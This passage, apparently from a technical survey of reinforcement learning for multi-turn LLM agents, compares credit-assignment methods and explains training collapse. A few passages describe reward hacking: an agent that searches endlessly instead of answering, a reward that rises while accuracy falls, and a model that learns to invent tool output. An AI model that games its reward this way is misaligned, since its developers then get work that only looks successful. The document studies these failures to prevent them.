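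### From the theorems to large networks

The positive theorems show that the data contain enough information, but not that PPO or GRPO can extract it. Chen and colleagues' main algorithm has to search all candidate reward and value functions for the most optimistic pair that fits the data, and nobody knows how to do that for functions as complex as large neural networks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse a version of the method that developers use, but their model trains only its final layer, while real training also changes the internal features that layer depends on. Their model also assumes a single correct answer, whereas a real bug has many correct patches.

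The exponential lower bounds are worst-case results, which prove that some task in a family is that hard but not that typical software tasks are. Few real tasks demand perfection at every step, because an agent can recover from a fruitless search. Pretraining also rules out most useless commands. The agent trained by Golubev and colleagues already solved 20 per cent of benchmark problems when its reinforcement learning began, much better than the random guessing in the proofs.

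The sample-complexity results treat one decision process at a time, but developers train one network on thousands of tasks. Skill from easy tasks may raise the chance of success on hard ones until groups of attempts at the hard tasks also include both successes and failures. Training on many tasks can also hurt performance, because an update for one task changes the weights the model uses for all the others. None of these theorems accounts for runs in which performance suddenly collapses.

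They also take the reward as given. In the analyses of scalar rewards, the label may be noisy but must equal the true return on average. A test that consistently accepts a faulty patch violates this assumption, and collecting more trajectories can't correct the error.

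## Experiments on dividing credit among steps

Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways to replace the single average per task with a separate baseline for each step. They train the same model on the same tasks with different update rules and compare success rates. Such an experiment can show that a rule improves training, at least for that model in that environment.

### Two simulated worlds

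Most of these experiments use the same two environments. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a home, with 4,639 tasks of six types. In one, the agent has to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent reads short descriptions of what is on each table or shelf, picks from a list of available actions, and has up to 50 steps to finish. WebShop imitates a shopping site with over 1.1 million products. The agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request, such as a grey shirt in a given size for under 50 dollars, usually within 15 steps.

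In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Feng, Xue and colleagues used an experimental design that later researchers largely copied. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for each invalid action. All methods ran for 150 updates with the same learning rate for the model and the same KL penalty.

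### Comparing actions taken in the same place

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, relies on the fact that agents in such worlds keep coming back to the same places. After the eight attempts at a task, it looks for states that occur more than once, in different attempts or within one, and collects the actions the agent took there. Each action gets the discounted return from that step onward, with γ = 0.95. GiGPO then applies the group-relative formula a second time, within each state:

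step advantage = (return − mean return at this state) / standard deviation at this state

total advantage = trajectory advantage + ω × step advantage

The trajectory advantage is the one from GRPO, and Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1 without tuning it.

Suppose one attempt opens a blue shirt from a results page at step 2, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens a grey shirt at step 4 and buys it at step 6. Another attempt reaches the same results page, clicks "next page" and eventually fails. If success is worth 1, the returns are 0.95⁴ = 0.81 for the blue shirt, 0.95² = 0.90 for the grey shirt and 0 for the next page. The mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the step advantages are +0.60, +0.81 and −1.41.

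The wrong click still gets positive credit because its attempt succeeded, and only the discount makes its credit differ from the right click's. Without discounting, every step of an attempt would have the same return, and GiGPO would change only the baseline and the scale. Grouping the states and computing the advantages adds about half a second to an update that takes six minutes.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the spread over three random seeds. RLOO is a group-relative method that compares each attempt with the mean of the other seven.

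| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 ± 3.1 | 80.4 ± 2.7 | 51.5 ± 2.9 | 68.7 ± 5.1 |
| RLOO | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 75.5 ± 4.6 | 52.1 ± 6.7 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 72.8 ± 3.2 |

On ALFWorld, GiGPO beat GRPO by 13 to 14 points at both model sizes, far more than the spread between seeds. Its lead on WebShop was 7 to 8 points, which is less certain with three seeds. PPO's poor result with the small model is weak evidence against critics, because a critic also has to be trained and the same settings may suit one kind of method better than the other. With the 7B model, PPO beat GRPO in both environments.

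Feng and colleagues also tried GiGPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The overall result on ALFWorld hardly changed (86.1 per cent for the small model), but success at examining an object under a lamp, one of the harder task types, rose from 67.5 to 76.5 per cent. The penalty for invalid actions may be one reason. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail and one of them contains a single invalid action, the returns are seven zeros and one −0.1. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one of the eight to fail. The whole update for that task then comes from a penalty one-hundredth the size of the main reward.

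### A lucky action

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, object that GiGPO gives too much weight to single observations. In their example, the agent visits a state eight times. It takes action A seven times and succeeds six times, and it takes action B once and succeeds. B has the higher success rate, but it may well be the worse action.

Ignoring discounting, the mean return is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. GiGPO therefore gives +0.38 to B and to each success with A, and −2.65 to the one failure with A. The credits for A average −0.05, so the step advantage favours B.

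Li and colleagues' alternative, ECPO, first pools all uses of the same action and then pulls each action's mean towards the mean of the whole state:

shrunk mean = (n × action's mean + κ × state's mean) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the agent took the action, and κ = 2. B's mean drops from 1 to (1 + 1.75) / 3 = 0.917, and A's rises from 0.857 to (6 + 1.75) / 9 = 0.861. ECPO subtracts the state's mean from each adjusted mean and divides the result by the standard deviation across actions.

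A gate then multiplies the result by the share of the variance in returns that lies between actions rather than within them. (A further factor lowers the weight of states with few visits, but with eight visits it is almost exactly 1.) In the example, the variance is 0.0022 between actions and 0.1071 within them, so the gate is only 0.02. Knowing which action the agent took barely helps predict whether it succeeded.

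| Step credit | Each success with A | The failure with A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Pooled by action, no shrinkage | −0.20 | −0.20 | +1.40 |
| Pooled and shrunk | −0.45 | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| Pooled, shrunk and gated (ECPO) | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

In this example, the gate accounts for nearly all of the reduction in B's credit. Shrinkage reduces B's lead over the state's mean to a third, from 0.125 to 0.042. But it also reduces the standard deviation across actions by almost as much, so dividing by that standard deviation nearly cancels the shrinkage. Li and colleagues derive a threefold reduction in credit for lucky actions by assuming that the divisor stays the same, but here it shrinks. Before the gate is applied, B would receive over three times as much credit as under GiGPO.

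The gate may also be weaker in practice than in the main formula. Li and colleagues describe an optional lower limit of 0.5 for states at least seven steps into the task that meet a few other conditions. With that limit, B would get +0.67, again more than GiGPO gives it.

The objection needs a qualification, because GiGPO's mistake is noise more than a consistent preference for rare actions. If B had failed, the mean would have been 0.75, and GiGPO would have given B −1.73. An action that really works half the time would thus receive +0.38 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails. The average is −0.68, so GiGPO discourages such an action on average. Li and colleagues' formula for the expected error counts only the cases in which B succeeds. Noise can still do damage, and the share of states at risk, where the agent repeats one action and tries others only once, grew from 9 to 28 per cent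 during training as the agent settled into habits.

The gate and shrinkage improved training by similar amounts. With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GiGPO reached 87.5 per cent, shrinkage alone 89.8, the gate alone 89.6 and both together 92.7. The version with shrinkage also pools the uses of each action, so A's one failure no longer gets so much less credit than its successes. No version pools without shrinking, so shrinkage's 2.3-point gain over GiGPO may come from pooling.

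ECPO's advantage was smaller with the 7B model, at 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. Doubling the attempts per task helped more than using ECPO. Going from four attempts to eight raised GiGPO from 71.9 to 87.5 per cent, while ECPO added 4 to 5 points at each group size. However, doubling the attempts also doubles the number of trajectories to collect, whereas ECPO's calculations add less than a second per update.

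### The same place with a different past

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, point out that GiGPO compares visits to the same state as if they were equal, even when the earlier steps differ. At the same kitchen counter, an agent that has already cleaned the mug is closer to success than one that is still looking for it, whatever it does next. The paper's agents see the last few steps in the prompt, so two actions taken in the same state may be responses to different prompts.

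He and colleagues describe the resulting errors as bias in the advantages. This is right for any single step, because an action gets credit for progress made before it. The average update is affected less, because a baseline that ignores part of the history still leaves the policy gradient correct on average. Mixing different histories mainly adds noise, and dividing by each group's standard deviation changes how much weight different states receive.

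Comparing only steps that share their recent history would fix this, but it leaves few steps to compare. In one set of He and colleagues' runs, about 90 per cent of WebShop steps shared their current state with another step, but only 40 per cent also shared the two states before it, and 9 per cent the four before it. Training failed when it used only steps whose full histories matched.

HGPO therefore computes an advantage at every length of shared history and averages them, with more weight on longer matches. If the prompt holds two earlier steps, the weights are 1/6 when only the current state matches, 2/6 when one earlier state also matches and 3/6 when both do. Shorter matches provide more steps to compare, but the comparison is less fair. The choice of weights matters about as much as the method. Equal weights raised the small model's ALFWorld result from 92.8 to 94.3 per cent with two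 remembered steps, but lowered it from 94.9 to 92.1 with four.

Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such comparisons provide no signal. With exact matching of observations and history, 33.7 per cent of WebShop steps and 44.5 per cent of ALFWorld steps received none, because either no other step matched or all the matching steps had the same return.

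For these steps, Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, adds a measure of progress. It estimates the value V of a state as the average return of the attempts that passed through it, and credits each step with the change in value, V(next state) − V(current state). A step from a state with value 0.2 to one with value 0.6 receives +0.4, before scaling, even if no other attempt tried a different step from the same state. When a state has few visits, ProGPO estimates its value partly from states that the model represents similarly. The method still left 22.3 per cent of WebShop steps and 33.1 per cent of ALFWorld steps with no signal, because many states lacked a reliable estimate or had the same value as the next state.

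The researchers behind these refinements each ran GiGPO again for comparison. The table shows success on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model.

| Experiment | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Liu, ProGPO | 85.5 ± 1.3 | 90.1 ± 1.1 |
| Li and colleagues, ECPO | 87.5 ± 0.6 | 92.7 ± 0.7 |
| He and colleagues, HGPO, two remembered steps | 90.2 ± 0.2 | 92.8 ± 1.1 |
| He and colleagues, HGPO, four remembered steps | 93.3 ± 1.1 | 94.9 ± 0.9 |

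Every refinement beats GiGPO in its own experiment, but GiGPO's results vary by almost 8 points, more than any refinement adds. GiGPO with four remembered steps did better than ECPO or ProGPO did in their own experiments, and a longer memory is a much simpler change than a new update rule. Comparisons across papers therefore can't rank these methods. The spreads also understate the uncertainty. He and colleagues varied the seed only when they tested the finished model, so their spreads leave out differences between training runs.

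GiGPO's gain over GRPO looks sturdier. In Fan and Liu's own runs, GRPO reached 75.8 per cent on ALFWorld, about 10 points below GiGPO. It is less clear which part of GiGPO produces the gain. Feng and colleagues found that removing the trajectory advantage lowered performance substantially. However, He and colleagues trained on step advantages alone and got 90.9 per cent with two remembered steps, slightly more than with GiGPO, and adding the trajectory advantage to HGPO lowered its ALFWorld results.

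Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, address both luck and history. They match steps by the current state and by the parts of the task already completed. To guard against lucky results, they split the eight attempts into two halves and use the outcomes in one half to decide which of two actions from the other half was better, so an attempt's own lucky result can't make its action look better.

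Over three full training runs per setting, the method improved on a strong baseline on ALFWorld by 1.0 point with the 1.5B model, to 93.7 per cent, and by 1.5 points with the 7B model, to 96.3 per cent. Scores this high leave little room to measure differences between good methods. On WebShop, the gains were 4.0 and 5.2 points with newer Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights. But the version of the method used on WebShop draws on details from the program that scores purchases, such as whether the price and colour match, so part of the gain may come from this extra information.

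### A critic for each turn

A critic can estimate the value of a state that occurs only once, because it generalises from similar ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, a different team from the one behind ECPO, changed where the critic makes its predictions. Ordinary PPO for language models has it predict the final reward after every token. Turn-PPO has it predict once per turn, after the tool output and before the model responds. The whole response then receives one advantage:

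δₙ = rₙ + γ Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ

Aₙ = δₙ + γλ Aₙ₊₁

The quantity δₙ measures how much the prospects of success changed during turn n. If a search raises the predicted chance of success from 0.05 to 0.60, δ is about 0.55. The parameter λ sets how much later changes also count. At λ = 0, the search gets credit only for its immediate effect, which is precise if the critic is accurate but misleading otherwise. At λ = 1 with no discounting, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, as in the version of PPO described earlier. This estimate depends less on the critic but includes the noise from all later turns.

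Counting steps in turns rather than tokens makes values of γ and λ between 0 and 1 usable. A discount of 0.99 per turn preserves much of a distant reward, but the same discount per token reduces a reward 1,000 tokens away to 0.004 per cent of its value. Token-level PPO therefore needed γ and λ to be exactly 1, whereas Turn-PPO worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the average reward on WebShop was 0.72 for GRPO, 0.73 for token-level PPO and 0.75 for Turn-PPO. The gap between the two PPO methods was wider in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to marked squares and some moves can't be undone. The 3B model scored 1.93 with token-level PPO and 2.29 with Turn-PPO, and the 7B model scored 2.90 and 3.74. GRPO training was unstable in Sokoban and collapsed.

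These differences can't all be attributed to better credit. Turn-PPO also applies PPO's clipping to whole responses, which blocks more of the large updates. On WebShop, PPO used one attempt at each of 256 tasks per round, while GRPO used 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, so the methods with a critic trained on a much wider variety of tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how much the average rewards vary across seeds, and a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance. Still, the result fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a critic's predictions change mostly between turns.

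### Judging actions in hindsight

*From Outcomes to Actions* estimates a step's value by looking back from the result. For a given state, one can compare how often the agent takes an action in successful attempts with how often it takes that action overall. By Bayes' rule, this ratio measures how much the action improves the odds:

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success)

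If the agent searches in 40 per cent of all attempts but in 60 per cent of the successful ones, the ratio is 1.5. This means that attempts with a search succeed 1.5 times as often as attempts overall.

The ratio is hard to estimate for language because two searches for the same fact can use different words and would then count as unrelated actions. The method, HPO, uses a pretrained encoder to place each pair of state and action in a space where similar meanings lie close together. It then fits a score that is high where successful attempts concentrate and low elsewhere, and that changes only gradually with distance. Paraphrases therefore get similar scores, and evidence about one phrasing also informs the scores of the others. HPO combines these step scores with the usual trajectory advantage.

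A fixed set of earlier successes can be used in place of current ones, which helps when success is rare. The method is weak where steps with similar meanings have different consequences. Commands to delete two different files mean almost the same thing, but one of the files may be essential.

*From Outcomes to Actions* reports less noise in training and gains on several long tasks. On the common benchmarks, hindsight methods have so far matched methods based on recurring states but not clearly beaten them. Zhang and colleagues list results for another hindsight method, HCAPO, which reached 87.0 ± 4.1 per cent on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model and 91.4 ± 2.3 per cent with the 7B model, both within a point of GiGPO.

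### Rewards along the way

Methods that use recurring states, critics or hindsight all redistribute the information in the final result across the steps. Process rewards add new information, but the designer has to decide how much to reward a good step, and a simple choice can make training worse.

Suppose a search agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for every search that returns results. An agent that answers correctly after three such searches earns 1.3, while one that makes 20 and never answers earns 2.0. Training then favours searching without answering.

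Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When an agent has learned to exploit a reward with several components, Verma suggests making the additional rewards depend on a correct answer. In the example, the agent that never answers would then earn nothing. The drawback is that failed attempts again provide little information about which of their steps were good, the problem that process rewards were added to address.

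Rewarding each step for the change in value avoids giving the agent an incentive to loop between states. If each step's reward is V(next state) − V(current state), the undiscounted rewards over an attempt sum to the final value minus the initial value, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. Fan and Liu's progress credit has this form, as does a critic's δ on the turns before the final reward. The guarantee holds only if the values stay fixed, but training keeps re-estimating them.

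Zhang and colleagues use step information more cautiously. They record which parts of a task the agent has completed, but only to decide which actions to compare. The final result still determines which action was better, so the agent gets no credit for completing a sub-goal that doesn't improve that result.

### From household tasks to open-ended work

GiGPO and its refinements depend on repeated states, and some of the repetition comes from the agent's mistakes. Early in Feng and colleagues' training, over 20 per cent of the groups contained ten or more visits to the same state, often because the agent was looping or issuing invalid commands. Later the groups settled at six to eight visits, about one for each attempt. Stronger models repeat states less from the start. In He and colleagues' experiments with two remembered steps, history-aware grouping raised scores by an average of 3.4 points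 with the 1.5B model but only 0.7 with the 7B model.

Coding tasks have fewer repeated states. The eight attempts at the DeepChem bug all begin with the same report and the same files, so their first commands are comparable. Once one attempt edits a file and another writes a test script, their sandboxes may never match again. When no states match, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Looser matching would find more pairs, but it could treat a working program and a broken one as the same state, since the two can differ by one character. Li and colleagues' results with ECPO are consistent with this. On question answering with a search engine, where an agent has at most four turns, ECPO gained about one point over GiGPO.

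A sandbox lets a developer create repeated states deliberately, by saving the files and running processes at some point in an attempt, restoring them several times and comparing what happens after different commands. Feng and colleagues reject doing this at every step because it would take too much computation. Eight continuations from each of 40 steps would mean 320 partial attempts for a single original one, each with its own test run. Saving only a few decisive moments would take less computation, but the developer would first need a way to identify them. A critic needs neither repeated states nor extra attempts, but the evidence for turn-level critics comes from a shopping site and a box puzzle, where progress is much easier to recognise than in a half-repaired program.

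## Experiments on why multi-turn training breaks down

A better update rule doesn't help if the training run collapses. Many runs with multi-turn agents improve at first, but then the success rate falls, the updates become erratic, and the model seldom recovers. Researchers have found several causes, including attempts that become too similar and tasks on which the agent never succeeds.

### Attempts that become too alike

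In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer", one safe and the other riskier but more rewarding. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes, where a step can carry it in the wrong direction. The other two environments were Sokoban, the box puzzle, and WebShop. The models had 3 billion weights for WebShop and 0.5 billion for the rest. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks.

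| Environment | Turns | Outcome of an action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | One | Random | Both methods collapsed, PPO later than GRPO |
| Sokoban | Several | Fixed | Both methods collapsed, PPO later than GRPO |
| Frozen Lake | Several | Random | GRPO was more stable than PPO |
| WebShop | Several | Fixed | Both methods kept improving |

Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic steadies training when it can predict the final reward, and that the random slips in Frozen Lake make this too hard. They attribute the success on WebShop to the model's existing knowledge of language and shopping. Training collapses even on Bandit, which has only one turn, so collapse doesn't require a long interaction.

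Early in Bandit training, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the names might imply, but later it repeated the same phrases. Because an update reinforces all the wording in a successful attempt, the next batch contains more of that wording and fewer alternatives to compare it with. Wang and colleagues call this loop the "Echo Trap".

The standard deviation of rewards often changed before the average did. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the standard deviation dropped sharply at update 40, and the average collapsed at update 90. In Bandit with PPO, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around update 70, and the average peaked at update 120. In Sokoban, both fell together near update 10, so the standard deviation gave no early warning. Spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, came later and usually meant that the run would not recover.

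A small spread in rewards is an ambiguous sign, because attempts also earn similar rewards once the agent has mastered a task. In Frozen Lake, the spread dropped while performance was near its best. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model distributes probability over possible next tokens, is also ambiguous. It normally declines steadily as an agent learns, but it rose quickly or fluctuated when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban, and it dropped sharply at step 30 in a search agent trained by Verma. A sudden change in entropy in either direction is therefore a better warning sign than a low value.

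Entropy can also stay high during what *RAGEN-2* (2026) calls template collapse, in which the model's reasoning may still vary from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the task. To detect this, *RAGEN-2* checks how well a piece of reasoning identifies the task it came from. With 64 tasks to choose from, completely generic reasoning would identify the right one only 1.6 per cent of the time. The paper links template collapse to low reward variance. If all attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, those rewards contribute little to the update, and regularisation terms such as a KL penalty dominate.

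The main remedy in *RAGEN* is to train only on tasks whose results vary between attempts. At each update, the system ranks tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards and discards the lowest-ranked. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75 per cent of the data postponed collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping 50 per cent prevented it during the experiment. Wang and colleagues keep 25 per cent by default. GRPO benefited less, perhaps because it already ignores tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward. PPO still makes updates on those tasks, using the critic's predictions.

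The full recipe also removes the KL penalty and raises PPO's upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. It delayed collapse and improved final success rates, but it did not preserve reasoning. In Sokoban, the reasoning text shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. That may have been harmless, since an agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7 per cent of levels, compared with 21.5 per cent for one trained with it. Reasoning mattered more in Bandit, where agents that reasoned scored 100 per cent on unfamiliar pairs of names and those that did not scored 81 per cent.

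In the Turn-PPO experiments, Li and colleagues had less success with the usual fixes. They examined the setting in which GRPO crashed most often, WebShop with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote long reasoning before each action. Neither removing the KL penalty nor removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the crash, and using more tasks with fewer attempts at each only delayed it. The spread of rewards during training also made them doubt that entropy collapse was the main cause. They blame GRPO's noisy advantages and its equal credit for every turn, which they think overtrain the easier turns, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

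These results suggest that collapse has more than one cause, but they don't refute the filtering remedy, because none of the three changes selected tasks by the spread of their rewards. Long reasoning seems to have been a large part of the problem in this case. With reasoning on, GRPO crashed and the two versions of PPO reached average rewards of 0.54 and 0.55, while GRPO with reasoning off reached 0.78 without crashing. PPO's critic needed a learning rate five to ten times that of the model, and slight changes to either rate could make a run fail.

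### Text that the model did not write

The policy gradient includes only the model's own choices, but a language model also assigns probabilities to the tokens in its tools' output. Training software therefore has to exclude those tokens explicitly. Loss masking does this by multiplying each token's term in the objective by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 otherwise.

Without a mask, a successful attempt would also make the model more likely to write the tool's output itself. The model could learn to invent test results instead of running the tests. If a 50-token command produced a 2,000-token log, the log would contribute forty times as many terms to the update as the command. After a failed attempt, the update would lower the probability of text the model didn't write. A critic needs similar treatment. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates advantages from one model-written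 token to the next, skipping the tool output between them.

Learning to predict tool output isn't harmful in itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained models to simulate terminals, websites and other environments, and found that this prepared them well for later work as agents. In the first stages of training, the models learned to predict the real output whether or not the agent succeeded. Even so, the team kept only 5 per cent of the tokens from turns in which a tool merely repeated its input.

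Masking doesn't stop tool output from influencing what the model writes next. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training as an assistant, to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Before reinforcement learning, giving the model Python lowered its score on the MATH-500 test from 52 to 18 per cent, so it evidently handled the new format badly.

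In one example, the interpreter's output contained tokens to which the model assigned extremely low probability. The model's own replies then began to include unlikely tokens too, which became part of the context for the next turn. By the fourth turn, the text was nonsense. Training went smoothly when Xue and colleagues limited the agent to a single response with at most one block of code, but with several turns, the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

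Unlikely tokens produce large updates. For each token, the size of the push on the model's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) is proportional to

√(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

where P(c) is the probability of the token the model wrote and the sum covers all possible tokens. If there are only two possible tokens, this factor is 0.14 when the model writes one with a probability of 0.9, and 1.41 when it writes one with a probability of 0.001.

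The ratio of new to old probability can make the push much stronger still, because PPO's clipping puts no upper limit on this ratio when the advantage is negative. If a token had a probability of 0.0001 when the model wrote it, and updates for other tokens have since raised that to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the push against the token is 100 times as strong.

Xue and colleagues found that a simple sign of such trouble is a response with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for example because the model stopped halfway or began repeating itself. They call this a void turn, and their method leaves out of the update every attempt that contains one. The table gives the 7B model's scores, in per cent, on two mathematics tests.

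| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| End an attempt at a void turn, but still train on it | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop attempts with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

For the first four methods, these are the best scores within 1,000 updates, so the gap isn't simply due to measuring them after a collapse. Masking individual tokens helped little, which suggests large gradients are only part of the problem. Credit assignment is probably another. Because GRPO also penalises the good turns before a void turn, the agent may learn to avoid multi-turn tool use. Dropping the attempt avoids penalising the good turns. It also means the update never directly discourages void turns, but counting them as failures worked much worse.

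The filter suits tasks in which every useful turn contains code or an answer. Xue and colleagues warn that void turns may not be a sign of trouble in other kinds of tasks. They also limited their agents to ten turns.

### Data from a different policy

PPO's ratio of new to old probability is an importance ratio, which corrects for data from a slightly different policy. Suppose the agent searched with probability 0.5 when it generated the data and would now search with probability 0.6. The old data contain too few searches, so each one gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If the agent's only other option is to edit, each edit gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

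The exact weight for a complete attempt is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of a thousand tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the weight is about 21,000, enough for one attempt to overwhelm the rest of the batch. PPO and GRPO avoid this by clipping each token's ratio separately. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this correction is not exact and that the error can compound as attempts get longer.

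Old weights are one source of mismatch. Many systems update the model while agents are still working, so long attempts may come from weights several versions old. In the system that Bai and colleagues use, an unfinished attempt continues under the new weights, so its early and late turns come from different policies. The system records each token's probability when the model generates it, so that the ratio has the right denominator. It also discards attempts that are too many versions behind.

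GRPO adds to the delay because it waits for the slowest attempt at each task. Bai and colleagues compared it with a critic-based method that can use each attempt as soon as it arrives. On mathematics with Python, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights scored 6.0 points lower with the critic-based method than with GRPO after 100 updates, but 1.4 points higher after 500. The critic caused the slow start because its errors had about six times the variance of the returns when updates to the agent began, which means it predicted returns much worse than a constant guess would have.

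To test the effect of old data, Wang and colleagues used each batch for one, five or ten updates. Agents learned faster and did better on unfamiliar tasks when every update used fresh attempts. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from a different kind of mismatch. In its method, the agent proposes several actions at each turn, and a search keeps the most promising partial attempts. The training data therefore contain better choices than the policy would usually make, and a wider search moves the data further from the policy. The table shows this distance, as KL divergence per step, for a 3B model on Frozen Lake.

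| Partial attempts kept | KL divergence per step | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 48.7 ± 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 60.7 ± 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 61.3 ± 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 60.9 ± 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 53.8 ± 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 45.1 ± 2.1 |

Small distances did no visible harm, but the widest search produced a worse agent than no search. A wider search may also change the data in other ways, such as how varied they are, so the point where performance began to fall can't be used as a general limit for stale data.

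A mismatch can arise even when the weights are identical. Li, Cao and colleagues note that some systems shorten or summarise the history while the agent works, but calculate probabilities from the full history during training. The ratio then compares the same token's probabilities in two different contexts. Storing the exact context of each turn and training on that addresses the mismatch directly. *RTPO* does this. It also trains on the last turn first and works backwards, comparing several continuations from the same point. It improved on methods with one score per trajectory by 21.5 per cent and on turn-level methods by 10.8 per cent. Because it changes the context, the credit assignment and the age of the data together, these gains don't show how much harm each problem causes.

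Developers often generate attempts with software built for speed and compute the updates with different software. The two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. An error of 0.1 in a token's logit changes its probability by about 10 per cent if the token is rare, but by only 0.1 per cent if its probability is 99 per cent. The relative differences therefore tend to be largest for rare tokens, which also cause the largest updates.

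Verma encountered this disagreement while training an agent on a multi-turn search task. In another case, compressing the model for faster generation changed which of its specialised sub-networks processed some tokens. Rounding and old weights both change the same ratio, so the damage they cause is hard to separate.

### Attempts that cannot succeed

Some mistakes make failure certain long before an attempt ends. In a Sokoban level that Djuhera and colleagues describe, the agent has to push a box down and then right. Pushing it right first looks like progress, but it leaves the box against a wall, and the agent can no longer get above the box to push it down. The agent then wanders until it runs out of turns. If all eight attempts begin with this push, they all fail, and GRPO has no successful attempt to compare them with.

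Searching during training can find successful attempts that the agent would usually miss. In the standard version, the agent tries four candidate actions per turn, and the search keeps the best two partial attempts. It can therefore keep an attempt in which the box is still reachable, even if the agent usually makes the wrong push. The search only selects the training data. The update still uses the original reward, and the finished agent works without a search.

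With the 3B model, the search raised success from 43.7 to 52.3 per cent on Sokoban, from 48.7 to 60.7 on Frozen Lake and from 70.3 to 85.3 on WebShop. The comparison runs already used the filter from *RAGEN*. The search took about twice as much generation, but extra generation alone didn't explain the gain. On Frozen Lake, success reached only 49.5 per cent with twice as many ordinary attempts and 49.8 with four times as many. Sokoban is the cleaner test because the search used the game's own rewards there, while additional scores for progress guided it in Frozen Lake and WebShop.

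The method needs an environment where the agent can try an action and then return to the earlier state. This is easy in a puzzle, harder in a software sandbox, and impossible after a real email has been sent. The agent also has to propose the right action at least occasionally, because the search can only select from the actions it proposes.

Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied behaviour that a model almost never produces. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model to fix software and to follow several rules for its final message. The table shows how often it followed four of these rules and its success at the coding tasks.

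| | Reward for coding only | GRPO with a reward for each rule | Targeted guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the solution | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Suggests further work | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Includes a Markdown table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Reports the commands it ran | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Solves the coding task | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

GRPO worked well for a habit the model already had, but the model never learned to include a table. Each run lasted 200 updates, with 32 attempts at each of 32 tasks per update, or about 205,000 attempts in total. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each attempt would probably not have occurred at all.

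Targeted guidance uses written hints to show the model what to change. When a turn breaks a rule, the system inserts a hint just before that turn and computes the probability that the same model would give each token with the hint in view. The update then moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities. In one test, the agent did not use a new option of its search tool even when the prompt included an example. It learned to use the option through guidance, and the update was strongest at the token where the old and new formats diverged. The system makes the whole comparison in the training software, which reduces the effect of numerical mismatch.

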